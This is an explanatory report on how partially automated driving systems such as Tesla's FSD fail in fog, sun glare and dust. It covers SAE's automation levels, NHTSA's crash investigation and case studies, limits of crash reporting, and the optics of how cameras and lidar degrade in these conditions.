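# Partially automated driving in fog, glare and dust: how it fails and what human takeover can do

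## What partial automation does and what it leaves to the driver

Partial driving automation steers, brakes and accelerates a car while a human driver watches the road and steps in when the system gets something wrong. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a well-known example. Despite the name, Tesla labels it a partial automation system, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating FSD crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust since October 2024.

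Fog, glare and dust can block much of a partially automated car's view of the road while leaving it able to keep moving. The system keeps steering and holding its speed, and the driver may get no sign that anything has changed. The driver then has to take over, and this handoff may have to happen within seconds and may start without a warning.

### The driving task and the six levels

Who is supposed to do what during a handoff depends on a scale of six levels. It comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a document in which a society of automotive and aerospace engineers sorts automation by how much of the "dynamic driving task" the system performs. The task is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic. It leaves out strategic choices, such as where to go and when. In a technically equivalent text, ISO and SAE International (2021), in *Taxonomy and definitions for terms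 related to driving automation systems*, break the task into six parts:

- steering
- speeding up and slowing down
- monitoring the surroundings, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing a response
- carrying out that response
- planning manoeuvres
- making the car conspicuous with lights, horn and signals

Monitoring and responding are together called object and event detection and response, or OEDR. This is the part of driving that fog impairs. A car can keep its lane very well by following the markings just beyond its bonnet while its cameras fail to detect a stationary lorry further ahead.

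SAE International defines a feature's operational design domain as the set of conditions the manufacturer designed it for, such as types of road, speeds, weather, light and time of day. One of its examples is a cruise control designed for access-controlled freeways in fair weather. Each feature has a single domain, which can combine many conditions, and the feature works as designed only when all of them are met. On a foggy freeway, that cruise control is outside its domain even if the road and the speed are ones it was designed for.

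Fallback is the response when the car leaves that domain or something breaks. A person resumes driving, or either the person or the system brings the car to a stable stop, which SAE International calls a minimal risk condition.

| Level | Name | Steering and speed | OEDR | Fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
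| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional automation | System | System | User, who becomes the driver | Limited |
| 4 | High automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it intends the system and the human to do, so testing the system cannot determine its level. A Level 2 system that drives for months without a mistake is still Level 2, and its driver still has every duty that goes with that level. SAE International describes the scale as technical, not legal. The scale imposes no requirements, and calling a feature Level 2 does not indicate whether it is safe.

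### Why the Level 2 driver cannot wait to be told

The OEDR column lists the driver at Level 2, even though these cars can slow for the vehicle in front and follow the lane. SAE International's explanation is that a Level 2 system has only limited OEDR, meaning that it cannot recognise or respond to some events. Nobody in the car can know in advance which events those will be, so the driver has to cover all events. The driver also decides whether using the system is appropriate, and takes back the whole task immediately whenever necessary.

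Drivers can monitor the road without staring at it constantly. In ordinary cars they sample the road and, in between, read signs or adjust the radio. SAE International counts this as monitoring so long as they see enough of the road to drive competently. It does not count waiting for a signal as monitoring. A person can hear a fire alarm without having monitored it, because the noise is enough to get their attention. SAE International calls this state receptivity and expects it of the person in the driver's seat at Level 3. For adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, it states outright that the driver should not wait for an alert. The Level 2 driver supervises in the same sense, though the system does more of the physical work.

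At Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task while it is on, and the human need not supervise. The system must therefore monitor its own limits and operate only within its domain. When it approaches the edge of that domain, it must issue what SAE International calls a request to intervene, early enough for the human to respond properly. It then continues driving for at least several seconds.

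Two examples from SAE International show how the time a human has to take over after a failure varies with the level of automation. In one, a camera fails in a Level 1 steering feature. The feature displays a malfunction message and switches off at the same moment, so the driver has to steer immediately. In the other, a radar fails in a Level 3 system. The system asks the human to take over, then slows down but keeps driving while the human gets ready. Level 2 resembles the first case because, under SAE's scheme, the human is already the driver and has no guaranteed time to prepare.

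Levels 2 and 3 also differ in who must keep the system within its domain, the conditions it is designed for, and this difference may matter more for fog. Level 2 systems have limited domains too, but SAE International requires only Level 3 and 4 systems to monitor and enforce theirs. A Level 3 system whose domain excludes fog must therefore be able to recognise fog. A Level 2 system with the same limit can stay on in thick fog and still meet the Level 2 definition, because the driver must decide when the weather is no longer suitable.

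SAE International has since revised the document. The short descriptors in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), dated 20 September, draw the line in plainer words. Level 2 needs "continual driver supervision", while Level 3 needs human driving "following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". (The society cautions that these descriptors are not the definitions. The detailed definitions given here are those of 2021.)

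Level 2 cars do warn their drivers. SAE International reserves the phrase "request to intervene" for Level 3, so the broader term "takeover request" is useful for any signal, at either level, that tells the driver to resume control. NHTSA (2026) wrote to Tesla in July asking for a list of FSD's driver-facing alerts, the conditions that trigger each one, and the conditions in which the system disengages and hands control to the driver. Takeover requests are useful at Level 2, but the driver's duty doesn't depend on them. In its explainer *levels of automation*, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade association, expects the Level 2 driver to be ready to take control "with or without warning".

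The division is clear on paper, but it sets out expected roles, which may differ from actual behaviour. ISO and SAE International point out that a driver who neglects to monitor the road still has the role of driver. The person responsible for noticing fog may therefore fail to notice it.

SAE International defines a system failure as a malfunction and excludes temporary lapses at Levels 1 and 2 that come from a system's inherent design limits. A working camera that loses the road in fog for half a minute would therefore seem not to count as a system failure. For the people in the car it is still a failure, and a silent one if the system neither detects nor reports it.

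### What counts as reduced visibility

NHTSA's letter defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the car cannot clear, such as airborne obscurants or light sources, and that keep the partial automation system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. NHTSA excludes ordinary rain and darkness because wipers and headlights can deal with them. It adds that exposure compensation may take care of light shining into a camera. That leaves fog, dust, smoke and any glare that remains after the adjustment.

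By this definition, no weather station could measure reduced visibility, because the same low sun might count as reduced visibility for one car but not for another with a better camera. The definition also does not refer to human eyesight, and a driver may see well enough in conditions in which the system fails.

Meteorologists define fog as a suspension of tiny water droplets near the ground that reduces horizontal visibility to less than one kilometre. Visibility distance is the distance at which the contrast of a dark object against the sky falls to a fixed threshold, commonly 5 percent. The one-kilometre limit suits weather reports better than driving, because it covers both fog with a visibility distance of 900 metres, which will trouble few motorists, and fog with a visibility distance of 50 metres, which is much harder to drive in.

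Dust is made of solid particles instead of droplets, but it also hangs in the air and shortens the visibility distance, so the same measure works for it. It tends to arrive differently, though. Wind off a dry field or a vehicle on a dirt shoulder can put a dense cloud across a short stretch of road, with clear air on either side.

Unlike fog and dust, glare can occur in clear air, when the visibility distance may be many kilometres. A strong light, usually a low sun or its reflection, shines into the eye or the lens and obscures the detail around it. Glare also depends on direction, so a bend in the road or the shadow of a bridge can end it suddenly, and the next bend can bring it back. A single figure for the density of the air cannot capture these changes.

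### From falling visibility to a driver's response

Despite these differences, fog, glare and dust can lead to a crash through the same sequence. Visibility falls, and the system's perception degrades. The system may fail to detect the loss or fail to warn the driver, who has to understand what is happening and act.

A car might be travelling on a motorway early in the morning with a Level 2 system on and the speed set for clear conditions. The road dips into a shallow valley with fog at the bottom, and traffic has stopped somewhere in the fog.

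As the car drives down the slope, the air thickens, and the distance at which anyone could see the last vehicle in the queue shrinks. Then the camera images begin to lose contrast, starting with the most distant parts of the scene. The lane markings close to the car remain sharp and the steering stays smooth. The system detects no vehicle ahead, so it holds its speed much as it would on an empty road, and to the driver the car seems to be coping.

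What happens next depends on degradation detection, which checks whether the sensors still pick up enough of the road and alerts the driver if they do not. NHTSA says this function may use the software's confidence scores for its own detections, or the status of the sensors. If the function misses the fog, the third step ends in a silent failure and the fourth step never comes. If it does register the fog, it may still not warn the driver. NHTSA asks Tesla separately about conditions that FSD recognises while staying engaged, conditions that make it disengage, and conditions that it cannot recognise. For conditions that lead to disengagement, the letter also divides the delay, during which the car keeps moving, into four intervals: from the obscurity coming into view to its recognition, from recognition to the decision whether to stay engaged, from first detection to any alert, and from the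 alert to disengagement.

If an alert does appear, the driver has to understand that the system can no longer be relied on to detect what lies ahead and that responding to it is the driver's job, and may miss either point. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes it is examining may have been unaware that conditions had impaired FSD, or unaware that they were responsible for stepping in. Drivers also can't learn from an alert about degraded visibility that there is a stationary queue ahead. A driver who has watched the fog build up needs very little explanation, but one whose mind has wandered may need tens of seconds to regain a sense of the situation, according to *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, and a drive can go from uneventful to fatal in that time.

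In the last step, the driver brakes or steers for the hard shoulder, if there is one, and the system gives up control as soon as the driver demands it. Noticing, understanding, deciding and acting together make up the takeover, the human part of the handoff. The driver does all this while looking through the same fog that made the cameras fail, and may not see the queue any sooner than they did.

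But the driver could have acted before the queue or any alert appeared, because the fog was visible from the top of the slope. A driver who takes over there and slows down goes straight from the first step to the last two, so it no longer matters whether the system would have detected the fog. Level 2 requires the driver to do this while the car is still driving smoothly and the dashboard shows no reason to intervene.

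## Crashes and near misses in fog, glare and dust

NHTSA opened its investigation with four crashes and now counts nine. For most of them, the public has only a report number. More is available on the one fatal crash: a video from the car, a police statement, the driver's written account and a lawsuit.

### The fatal crash near Rimrock, Arizona

According to a state police statement in CTV News' *U.S. to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*, the crash happened on Interstate 17 at Rimrock, about 100 miles (160 kilometres) north of Phoenix. It was just after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023, close to sunset. Two vehicles had collided and were blocking the left lane. A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to help direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y then hit the 4Runner and one of the two, a 71-year-old woman, who died at the scene.

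Her name was Johna Story. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that blinding sun glare had also caused the earlier collision, and describes the Tesla's speed only as high.

NHTSA dates the crash to 28 November. The two dates may refer to the same moment, because just after 5 p.m. in Arizona is just after midnight the next day in Coordinated Universal Time, which many data systems use.

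In 2025, Bloomberg News reconstructed the crash, partly from videos and photographs obtained through public-records requests. In the video from the Tesla, as described by the motoring site Carscoops, direct sunlight on the horizon hides the road ahead, but other signs of trouble are visible. A car in the right lane slows down, vehicles are stopped on the right shoulder, and a bystander waves at traffic to slow. The Tesla veers left, then back toward the road, and hits the parked 4Runner and Story head-on.

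The driver wrote in a statement for the police that everything had happened very fast. Cars had stopped in front of him, and by the time he saw them he "had no place to go to avoid them".

Carscoops points out that neither he nor the police officers mentioned FSD. The evidence that it was on comes from Tesla, which reported the crash to NHTSA under a federal order on driver-assistance crashes. NHTSA lists the crash among those in which a Tesla entered an area of reduced visibility with FSD engaged. Carscoops attributes the swerve to the driver but finds it uncertain exactly when FSD was on, which leaves the last few seconds unclear. These accounts don't include a speed or a time for his first steering or braking, so nobody can work out from them how long his takeover took.

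Carscoops also doubts that an earlier handoff would have helped, since the driver might not have seen the stopped cars any sooner. Even so, drivers who can't see the road can usually tell, and they can slow down without knowing what the glare is hiding. The slowing car and the waving bystander also gave him reason to brake, if he could see them. The video can't show for certain whether he could, because cameras and human eyes handle glare differently and people watching after a crash know where to look.

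The police didn't charge the driver. Raul Garcia, a state police spokesman, told reporters that the collision happened because the sun was in the driver's eyes. That explanation would apply equally to a driver in a car with no automation, and it doesn't address whether this driver was supervising FSD properly as he drove into the glare.

Story's daughter sued both Tesla and the driver. The case settled in 2026 on undisclosed terms, so there was no verdict on how to divide responsibility between them.

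The earlier collision makes it harder to blame the automation alone. Human drivers had already crashed in the same glare, and the published accounts mention no automation in those cars. We therefore can't conclude from the Rimrock crash that FSD handles a low sun worse than people do. But the driver in the right lane slowed down in that light, so the glare didn't make a crash inevitable for every driver.

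### A train in the fog in Ohio

The other well-documented case ended without injury, and the driver made most of the evidence public. On the morning of 8 May 2024, Craig Doty II was driving his Tesla in fog with FSD on, towards a railway crossing in Ohio where a train was passing. NBC San Diego's *A Tesla owner says his car's 'self-driving' technology failed to detect* draws on his dashcam video, the police report and a crash report that Tesla generated from the car's data at his request.

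The car held about 60 mph (97 km/h) on a road with a 55 mph limit. Doty then slammed on the brakes and steered off the road to the right. He missed the train, but the car hit the crossing arm, skidded off the road and was damaged beyond repair.

In the video, the moving boxcars and flashing red lights are visible through the fog for at least five seconds before the crash. At 60 mph a car covers about 134 metres in that time, and with hard braking on a dry road it can stop in roughly 50 metres. A driver who braked when the lights appeared could probably have stopped short of the crossing, even allowing for a second or two to react and some extra distance on a damp road.

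Doty said his hands were on the wheel throughout, and Tesla's data show that the car detected them just before the crash. He also seems to have noticed the train before he acted. "I was like there's no way it doesn't see the train," he told NBC News. If he was thinking this at the time, he spent some of those five seconds waiting for the car to respond. He had driven an estimated 20,000 miles with FSD and said that drivers "get complacent that it knows what it's doing".

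The driver said the car had also failed to slow for a moving train the previous November, at a crossing just after a sharp turn. He managed to stop that time, but hit the crossbar and damaged his windscreen. He blamed the turn and kept using the system. NBC San Diego does not mention fog in the earlier incident, so fog may not fully explain the second. FSD may have had trouble with trains or crossings in any weather.

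The police officer in Ohio cited Doty for failure to control his vehicle, an offence with a $175 fine, after he broke a crossing arm. Doty pleaded no contest and asked for leniency because FSD had been driving. The judge agreed to strike the citation if Doty or his insurer paid for the damage to the crossing. Doty accepted that the accident was his fault but also called the technology defective. In Arizona, a driver who also failed to take over in time faced no charge after a death, and the police treated the sun as an excuse. The Ohio officer did not treat fog the same way, perhaps because the lights were visible through it.

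Neither police report reliably describes what the automation was doing. The Arizona report does not mention FSD. The Ohio report describes the car as being in a "fully autonomous mode", which no Tesla on sale to the public had at the time. Later accounts can make the sequence of events even less clear. In a letter to NHTSA about railway crossings, Senator Markey's office describes FSD as having driven through the crossing arm, although by Doty's account he had already braked and taken over the steering.

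### The nine crashes in NHTSA's count

NHTSA reported nine incidents, all crashes, both when it closed the first stage of its investigation in March 2026 and when it opened the next. It counted two as injury incidents and one as a fatality incident, with one person injured and one killed in total.

Those figures look inconsistent because they list two injury incidents but only one injured person. Most likely, the fatal crash is now counted as both an injury incident and a fatality incident. In October 2024, when there were four crashes, NHTSA listed one injury incident and one fatality incident and described them as separate crashes. The five crashes added since then have not changed the number of people hurt or killed.

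*Tesla Full Self-Driving (FSD) Crashes Investigated After Fatality* matches the report numbers of the first four crashes to car models. Engadget's *Tesla's FSD is under federal investigation after four reduced-visibility crashes* gives the period in which the three non-fatal ones happened.

| NHTSA report number | Car | Date | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13781-8004 (Rimrock) | 2021 Model Y | 27 or 28 November 2023 | One pedestrian killed |
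| 13781-7181 | 2022 Model 3 | March to May 2024 | One person injured across these three Model 3 crashes |
| 13781-7381 | 2019 Model 3 | March to May 2024 | See above |
| 13781-7767 | 2022 Model 3 | March to May 2024 | See above |
| 13781-7964, 13781-8977 and 13781-9267 | Not in NHTSA's summaries | Not in NHTSA's summaries | No increase in the totals |
| Two crashes without a listed number | Not in NHTSA's summaries | Not in NHTSA's summaries | No increase in the totals |

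NHTSA's totals list the manufacturer as the source of information on the last two crashes. Information on the other seven came from reports under the federal order or from the media.

NHTSA is reviewing six further incidents that it calls "potentially related" but does not count in its total of nine crashes. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million, because NHTSA has added newer model years.

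For most of these crashes, the public can't tell whether the condition was glare, fog or airborne dust, because NHTSA's summaries list the three together. The summaries also leave out the type of road, the speed and what the driver did. NHTSA names dust as one of the conditions behind the first four crashes, but no individual dust crash has a public account comparable to the ones from Rimrock and Ohio.

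To get the missing details, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) for the location, road class and impact speed of every such crash, the number of visibility alerts during the drive, and the time from the last alert to the crash. The following month, Tesla asked the agency in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) to keep marked parts of its answers confidential. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) repeats most of the questions and adds requests for recreations of what the driver's screen would have displayed and renderings of the path FSD had planned. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA allowed more time for some of them in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

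NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD either failed to detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers led the agency to additional crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. At Rimrock, the Tesla also had a vehicle in its path, the 4Runner. The Ohio crash involved a different kind of obstacle, a train crossing the road. NHTSA's summaries of the investigation don't mention that crash, though a spokesperson said in 2024 that the agency knew of it and was seeking information from Tesla.

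"Engaged" has a broad meaning in these counts. In 2024 NHTSA asked about crashes in which FSD had been on at any point in the last 30 seconds before impact, and in 2026 it shortened the period to 15 seconds. Under either rule, a crash counts even if the driver took over several seconds earlier. That makes sense in an investigation of late handoffs, because a driver who takes over two seconds before a crash has very little chance to avoid it. But the count alone can't show whether FSD or the driver was in control at impact.

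NHTSA can include a crash in its investigation before anyone has established that fog or glare caused it. Its 2026 definition requires only that poor visibility was present, whether detected by the car, identified in a later assessment or merely alleged by a consumer.

NHTSA's focus on the system rather than the driver is fairly new. In its earlier investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, the agency found 467 crashes, with 54 injuries and 14 deaths. It closed that investigation after a recall meant to strengthen the checks on driver attention. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told reporters in 2024 that the agency had been "putting the onus on the driver rather than the car". In his view, the visibility investigation is about whether the car can detect hazards at all, however attentive the driver is. NHTSA is still considering the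 driver's role, though. It said in its 2024 letter that the drivers in the first four crashes may not have known they were responsible for choosing suitable conditions for FSD.

Other makers' systems have also been on in fatal crashes, but the best-known cases happened in ordinary darkness. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles at night on highways in Texas and Pennsylvania. One night in March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a barrier near roadworks on a Chinese expressway moments after its driver had taken over from the system. NHTSA does not count ordinary darkness as reduced visibility. These crashes are relevant to late takeovers and stationary obstacles, but they provide little evidence about the added effect of fog or glare.

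### What the crash records leave out

Almost everything NHTSA knows about such crashes starts with reports required by its 2021 Standing General Order. Carmakers must report a crash if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact and either someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle needed towing, according to the electric-car news site Electrek. Depending on the crash, the report is due within one or five days of the company learning about it.

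This threshold excludes every handoff that went well. No report follows if a driver sees fog ahead, switches the system off and slows down, or if the driver brakes at the last moment and stops a metre short of a queue. The reports therefore can't show how often drivers take over successfully in fog, or what share of attempts fail. Even Doty's first encounter with a train, in which he stopped the car but broke his windscreen, might not have met the threshold.

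The order also depends on manufacturers learning of crashes and recognising which ones they must report. The police report on the Rimrock crash did not mention FSD, so without Tesla's report the crash might have been recorded as an ordinary glare accident. According to NHTSA's dates, Tesla filed that report on 27 June 2024, seven months after the crash. The delay explains why the Rimrock crash has a higher report number than three crashes that happened months later.

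Late reports were common enough for NHTSA to open an audit of Tesla in 2025. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) lists more than 100 possibly delayed reports, many filed several months or more after the crash. The list includes one of the first four visibility crashes, number 13781-7181, but not the Rimrock crash, which was reported seven months after it happened. A long gap doesn't by itself break the rule, because the deadline runs from the day Tesla learned of the crash. NHTSA asked for that date in every listed case.

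According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection and said it had since fixed the fault. The agency wanted to know whether any older crashes were still missing, and whether faulty communication modules in the cars had kept data on some crashes from reaching Tesla's systems.

Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD on. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. The nine visibility crashes are only those the agency has found, so the actual number is unknown and may be higher.

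Redactions limit what outsiders can learn from the crash reports. Electrek found that Tesla blacks out the crash description, the software version and whether the system was designed for that road on nearly all of its reports. The website Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a typical entry, for a crash in Los Banos, California, in May 2025. A Model Y travelling at 65 mph hit a fixed object, and nobody reported an injury. The description is blacked out as possibly confidential business information, and the road type and weather are both listed as "Unknown". The crash isn't among those in NHTSA's visibility investigation, and readers can't tell from the public entry whether it should be.

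The same difficulty applies to deaths. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified further fatal crashes in which one of Tesla's systems was reportedly on, and questioned how much the public can learn from redacted federal records. Their finding doesn't link those deaths to fog or glare, but it is a reason not to assume that Rimrock, the only fatal crash of its kind that NHTSA has counted, is the only one that has happened.

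### Why the counts do not give a crash risk

Tesla accounts for roughly 85 percent of all Level 2 crash reports under the order, nearly 4,000 crashes by Electrek's count. Electrek also believes that Tesla drivers cover more miles with driver assistance than any other carmaker's customers, so Tesla's crash rate per mile may still be low.

To find out whether partial automation makes driving in fog more dangerous, a researcher would need to compare crashes per mile in fog with the system on and in manual driving. The ratio of these rates is the relative risk. For NHTSA's nine crashes, the only public figure is a partial count of crashes in fog with the system on.

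Without mileage data, crash counts can't show whether assisted driving in fog is safer than manual driving. Suppose, using invented figures, that a region had 10 crashes in fog with assistance on and 100 in manual driving. If drivers covered equal distances in fog both ways, the assisted crash rate would be a tenth of the manual rate. But if most people switched the system off when they saw fog, they might drive only one assisted mile for every hundred manual miles, and the assisted rate would be ten times the manual rate. Both assumptions about mileage are plausible.

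Even crash rates matched by weather could be misleading. Drivers who leave FSD on in fog may be more trusting or less experienced than those who switch it off, and they may use it on different roads. A fair comparison would also need fog of similar density and similar types of crash, because a count of collisions that required a tow truck isn't comparable with one that includes minor scrapes.

Tesla publishes comparisons of FSD with other driving. Senator Markey's office objected in a 2026 letter that the public is left with "a distorted picture of FSD safety". Even an accurate average over all driving would not show how FSD performs in fog or blinding glare. These conditions make up a small part of most people's driving, so a system could do badly in both and still have a good overall record.

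In 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage by model and driving mode. In July 2026, it asked for monthly mileage since July 2024, separated into FSD, Autopilot, cruise control and manual driving. It did not ask for a breakdown by weather or light in either request. With complete answers, the agency could calculate the rate of visibility crashes per mile driven with FSD, but not the rate per mile driven with FSD in fog or glare.

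## How fog, glare and dust impair cameras, lidar and radar

Fog, glare and dust, which NHTSA's crash summaries list together, each affect sensors differently, so a fix for glare may do nothing in fog. The effects also depend on which sensors a car has. FSD relies on cameras alone. Many other partially automated cars also carry radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves, and a few carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

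### Why distant objects fade in fog

A camera can pick out a car ahead only if the car looks darker or lighter than whatever is behind it. Fog shrinks that difference in two ways. Droplets knock some of the car's light off course before it reaches the lens, and they scatter daylight from the surrounding air into the same line of sight. Researchers call this extra light airlight. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) adds the two effects together to get the brightness that reaches the camera:

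L(d) = L₀·exp(−βd) + A·(1 − exp(−βd))

Here L₀ is the car's brightness from close up, A is the brightness of the sky at the horizon and d is the distance. The extinction coefficient β measures how quickly the fog removes light over distance. At a β of 0.03 per metre, each metre of fog removes about 3 percent of the remaining light.

Subtracting A from both sides gives L(d) − A = (L₀ − A)·exp(−βd). Dividing by A turns this difference into a contrast, and the result is Koschmieder's law, named after the German meteorologist who published it in 1924:

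C(d) = C₀·exp(−βd)

This law gives the visibility distance V, at which contrast falls to a threshold, usually 5 percent. A black object against the sky has a C₀ of 1, ignoring the minus sign, so exp(−βV) = 0.05 and V = ln(20)/β, or about 3/β.

In fog with a visibility distance of 100 metres, β is therefore about 0.03 per metre. A black object keeps 74 percent of its contrast at 10 metres, 22 percent at 50 metres, 5 percent at 100 metres and about 1 percent at 150 metres. Contrast falls fastest close to the car, where a driver may notice the loss least because nearby objects still have plenty of contrast.

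Most cars contrast less with their background than a black shape does against a bright sky. A grey car might start with a contrast of 0.3, which would fall to the 5 percent threshold at about 60 metres in fog with a visibility distance of 100 metres. A camera or a driver may therefore not make out a car 100 metres away in that fog. Lamps can be many times brighter than the fog around them, so tail-lights often appear before the vehicle does.

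β depends on the size and concentration of the droplets. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) calculates it with Mie theory, which describes how small spheres scatter and absorb light. The theory gives the amount of light that one droplet of a given radius removes at a particular wavelength, and multiplying by the concentration of droplets gives the total. The same amount of water blocks more light as many small droplets than as a few large ones, because the small droplets have more total surface area.

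### What a low sun does to a camera

Each pixel in a camera converts the light it collects during an exposure into a number with a maximum value. If the sun or its reflection brings the pixel to that maximum before the exposure ends, further light doesn't change the number. A white lorry and the bright sky behind it can then have identical values, and no later processing can separate them.

A shorter exposure keeps the bright pixels below their maximum, but it also darkens everything else. With the sun ahead, the camera faces the shaded side of the vehicles in front, so an exposure short enough for the sky can leave a stationary car too dark to detect. High-dynamic-range cameras reduce this problem by combining long and short exposures.

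Light also scatters inside the lens. *PaniCar* (2025), a study of how emergency lights affect driver-assistance cameras, lists manufacturing imperfections and microscopic scratches among the causes. Some of this light forms visible streaks and spots, and some spreads out as a faint veil. *Learning Latent Transmission and Glare Maps for Lens Veiling Glare Removal* (2025) found that such a veil lowers contrast across the whole image and shifts its colours. It tested two unusual lens designs, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a car camera, but any lens scatters some light, and a dirty windscreen scatters more.

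The veil adds the same brightness, G, to an object and its background, so the contrast against a background of brightness B falls from C to C·B/(B + G). A veil as bright as the background halves the contrast, and one three times as bright cuts it to a quarter.

Distance doesn't appear in this formula, so a veil reduces contrast by the same proportion for a car 10 metres ahead as for one at 100 metres, whereas fog hides only the farther car. A shorter exposure can deal with saturated pixels, but it dims the scene and the veil equally, so the picture stays washed out.

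*Analysis of SWIR Imaging Detection Performance Under Adverse Environmental Conditions* (Mehra, Riffard and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary cameras with shortwave-infrared ones, which record light just beyond the visible range, using paired driving images taken in sun, cloud, rain and snow. The ordinary camera did as well or better in most tests. The team then searched about 100,000 pairs for cases where infrared had a clear advantage and kept 532, with windscreen glare as one of four recurring situations. These pairs show that an ordinary camera can fail in glare even if it performs well on average, but they don't show how often infrared would help, because the team selected them for its successes.

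Few studies have measured how glare affects object detection. *PaniCar* notes that earlier work mostly examined image quality in single pictures, often with flare from street lamps. Results from one combination of camera, sun angle and windscreen are also hard to apply to another.

### Lidar loses signal in both directions

A lidar sends out a laser pulse and times the echo. The light crosses the fog twice, so an object at range R returns exp(−2βR) of the signal it would return in clear air, where β is the fog's extinction coefficient. In fog with a visibility distance of 100 metres, the returned signal is 5 percent of its clear-air strength for an object 50 metres away and 0.25 percent for one 100 metres away.

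These figures are not directly comparable with the camera's 22 and 5 percent, even though they look much worse. A camera needs a difference in brightness between an object and its background, while a lidar needs an echo that stands out from noise. The strong echo from a number plate can still be detectable after a loss that makes the echo from dark paintwork undetectable.

Car lidars typically use wavelengths of 905 or 1,550 nanometres. Fog droplets are roughly 1 to 40 micrometres across, about as large as those wavelengths or larger, and scatter the laser light strongly. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) applied the resulting loss of light, on the way out and back, to a simulated 64-channel lidar. At a visibility of 50 metres, the lidar received almost nothing from beyond about 36 metres.

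Droplets also reflect light straight back to the sensor. If their echo is stronger than the one from a car beyond them, the lidar records a point in empty air. Most lidars output only the two or three strongest echoes along each ray, so a false echo can also replace a real one.

Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, measured this in fog from a fog machine. They parked one to three vehicles 10 to 20 metres from a lidar in an outdoor car park, put the fog in between, and recorded the complete returning signal before the sensor reduced it to points. They checked how often the object's echo was among the strongest.

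In the lightest fog, where objects kept at least 70 percent of their normal signal, the object was among the three strongest echoes for 87.1 percent of the rays. In the heaviest fog, where the signal fell below 40 percent of normal, that share was 34.9 percent, and the object gave the strongest echo for only 11.6 percent of the rays. A lidar that kept only the strongest echo from each ray would therefore have missed nearly nine-tenths of the points on the cars.

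An echo can weaken that much without extreme weather. By the two-way formula, fog with a visibility distance of 100 metres removes about 60 percent of the signal from a car 15 metres away. But Ikeda and colleagues deliberately concentrated the fog in front of the cars. A dense patch can produce a sharper false echo than the same amount of fog spread along the path, so their percentages may not hold for natural fog. They argue for software that works on the full signal but have not yet published results on how many hidden cars it would recover.

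Another approach is to use frequency-modulated lidar, which sends a continuous beam with a changing frequency and calculates distance and speed from the frequency of the returning light. *AevaScenes* (2026), a dataset named after the lidar maker Aeva, presents such a sensor as accurate in severe sun glare and claims "minimal degradation in fog". The claim about glare is plausible, because the receiver responds to its own modulated beam and is largely unaffected by sunlight.

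The fog claim needs more caution because droplets also scatter a continuous beam. *Metrology-grade mid-infrared spectroscopy for multi-dimensional perception* (2026) describes standard near-infrared versions as severely attenuated in fog and smoke. The paper promotes a competing lidar with a longer wavelength. In a fog chamber, that lidar's signal remained readable in fog thick enough to cut light at 1,064 nanometres by a factor of 100,000. This laboratory experiment provides little evidence about cost or performance on a moving car.

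### How dust differs from fog

Koschmieder's law also applies inside a dust cloud, and the total contrast loss depends on density multiplied by thickness. A dust cloud 10 metres thick with a β of 0.3 per metre leaves 5 percent of the contrast, the same as 100 metres of fog with a β of 0.03 per metre.

Fog and dust look different in camera images, though. In even fog, objects fade gradually with distance, while the road in front of a dust cloud can be sharp right up to the edge and almost invisible beyond it. Dust particles are irregularly shaped and absorb more light than water droplets do, which can tint and darken the scene. They can also settle on a lens or sensor cover and keep blocking it after the car has left the cloud.

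Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues (2026), in *Autoware in Construction*, tested lidar in dust on a large dump truck running open-source driving software. A lidar pulse can produce several echoes, and many lidars let the user choose which to keep. When the lidar kept the strongest echo, nearby dust dominated the picture. Keeping the last echo, which came from the farthest point the sensor could detect, preserved more of the ground and the objects behind the dust.

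They also found that dust returned weak echoes, while traffic cones and a mannequin behind the cloud returned strong ones. Their software therefore deletes weak points, but it locates the ground first because ground seen through dust also returns weak echoes. A dark object behind thick dust might do the same, and the filter would then delete it along with the dust. The paper shows example scenes but gives no detection rates. A construction truck also has more time to respond than a car on a motorway.

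Smoke and airborne particles can also reduce the number of valid lidar returns and change where they appear, according to *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026), a paper on tunnels and other underground spaces. The paper proposes relying more on radar when that happens.

### Why radar gets through, and what it can miss

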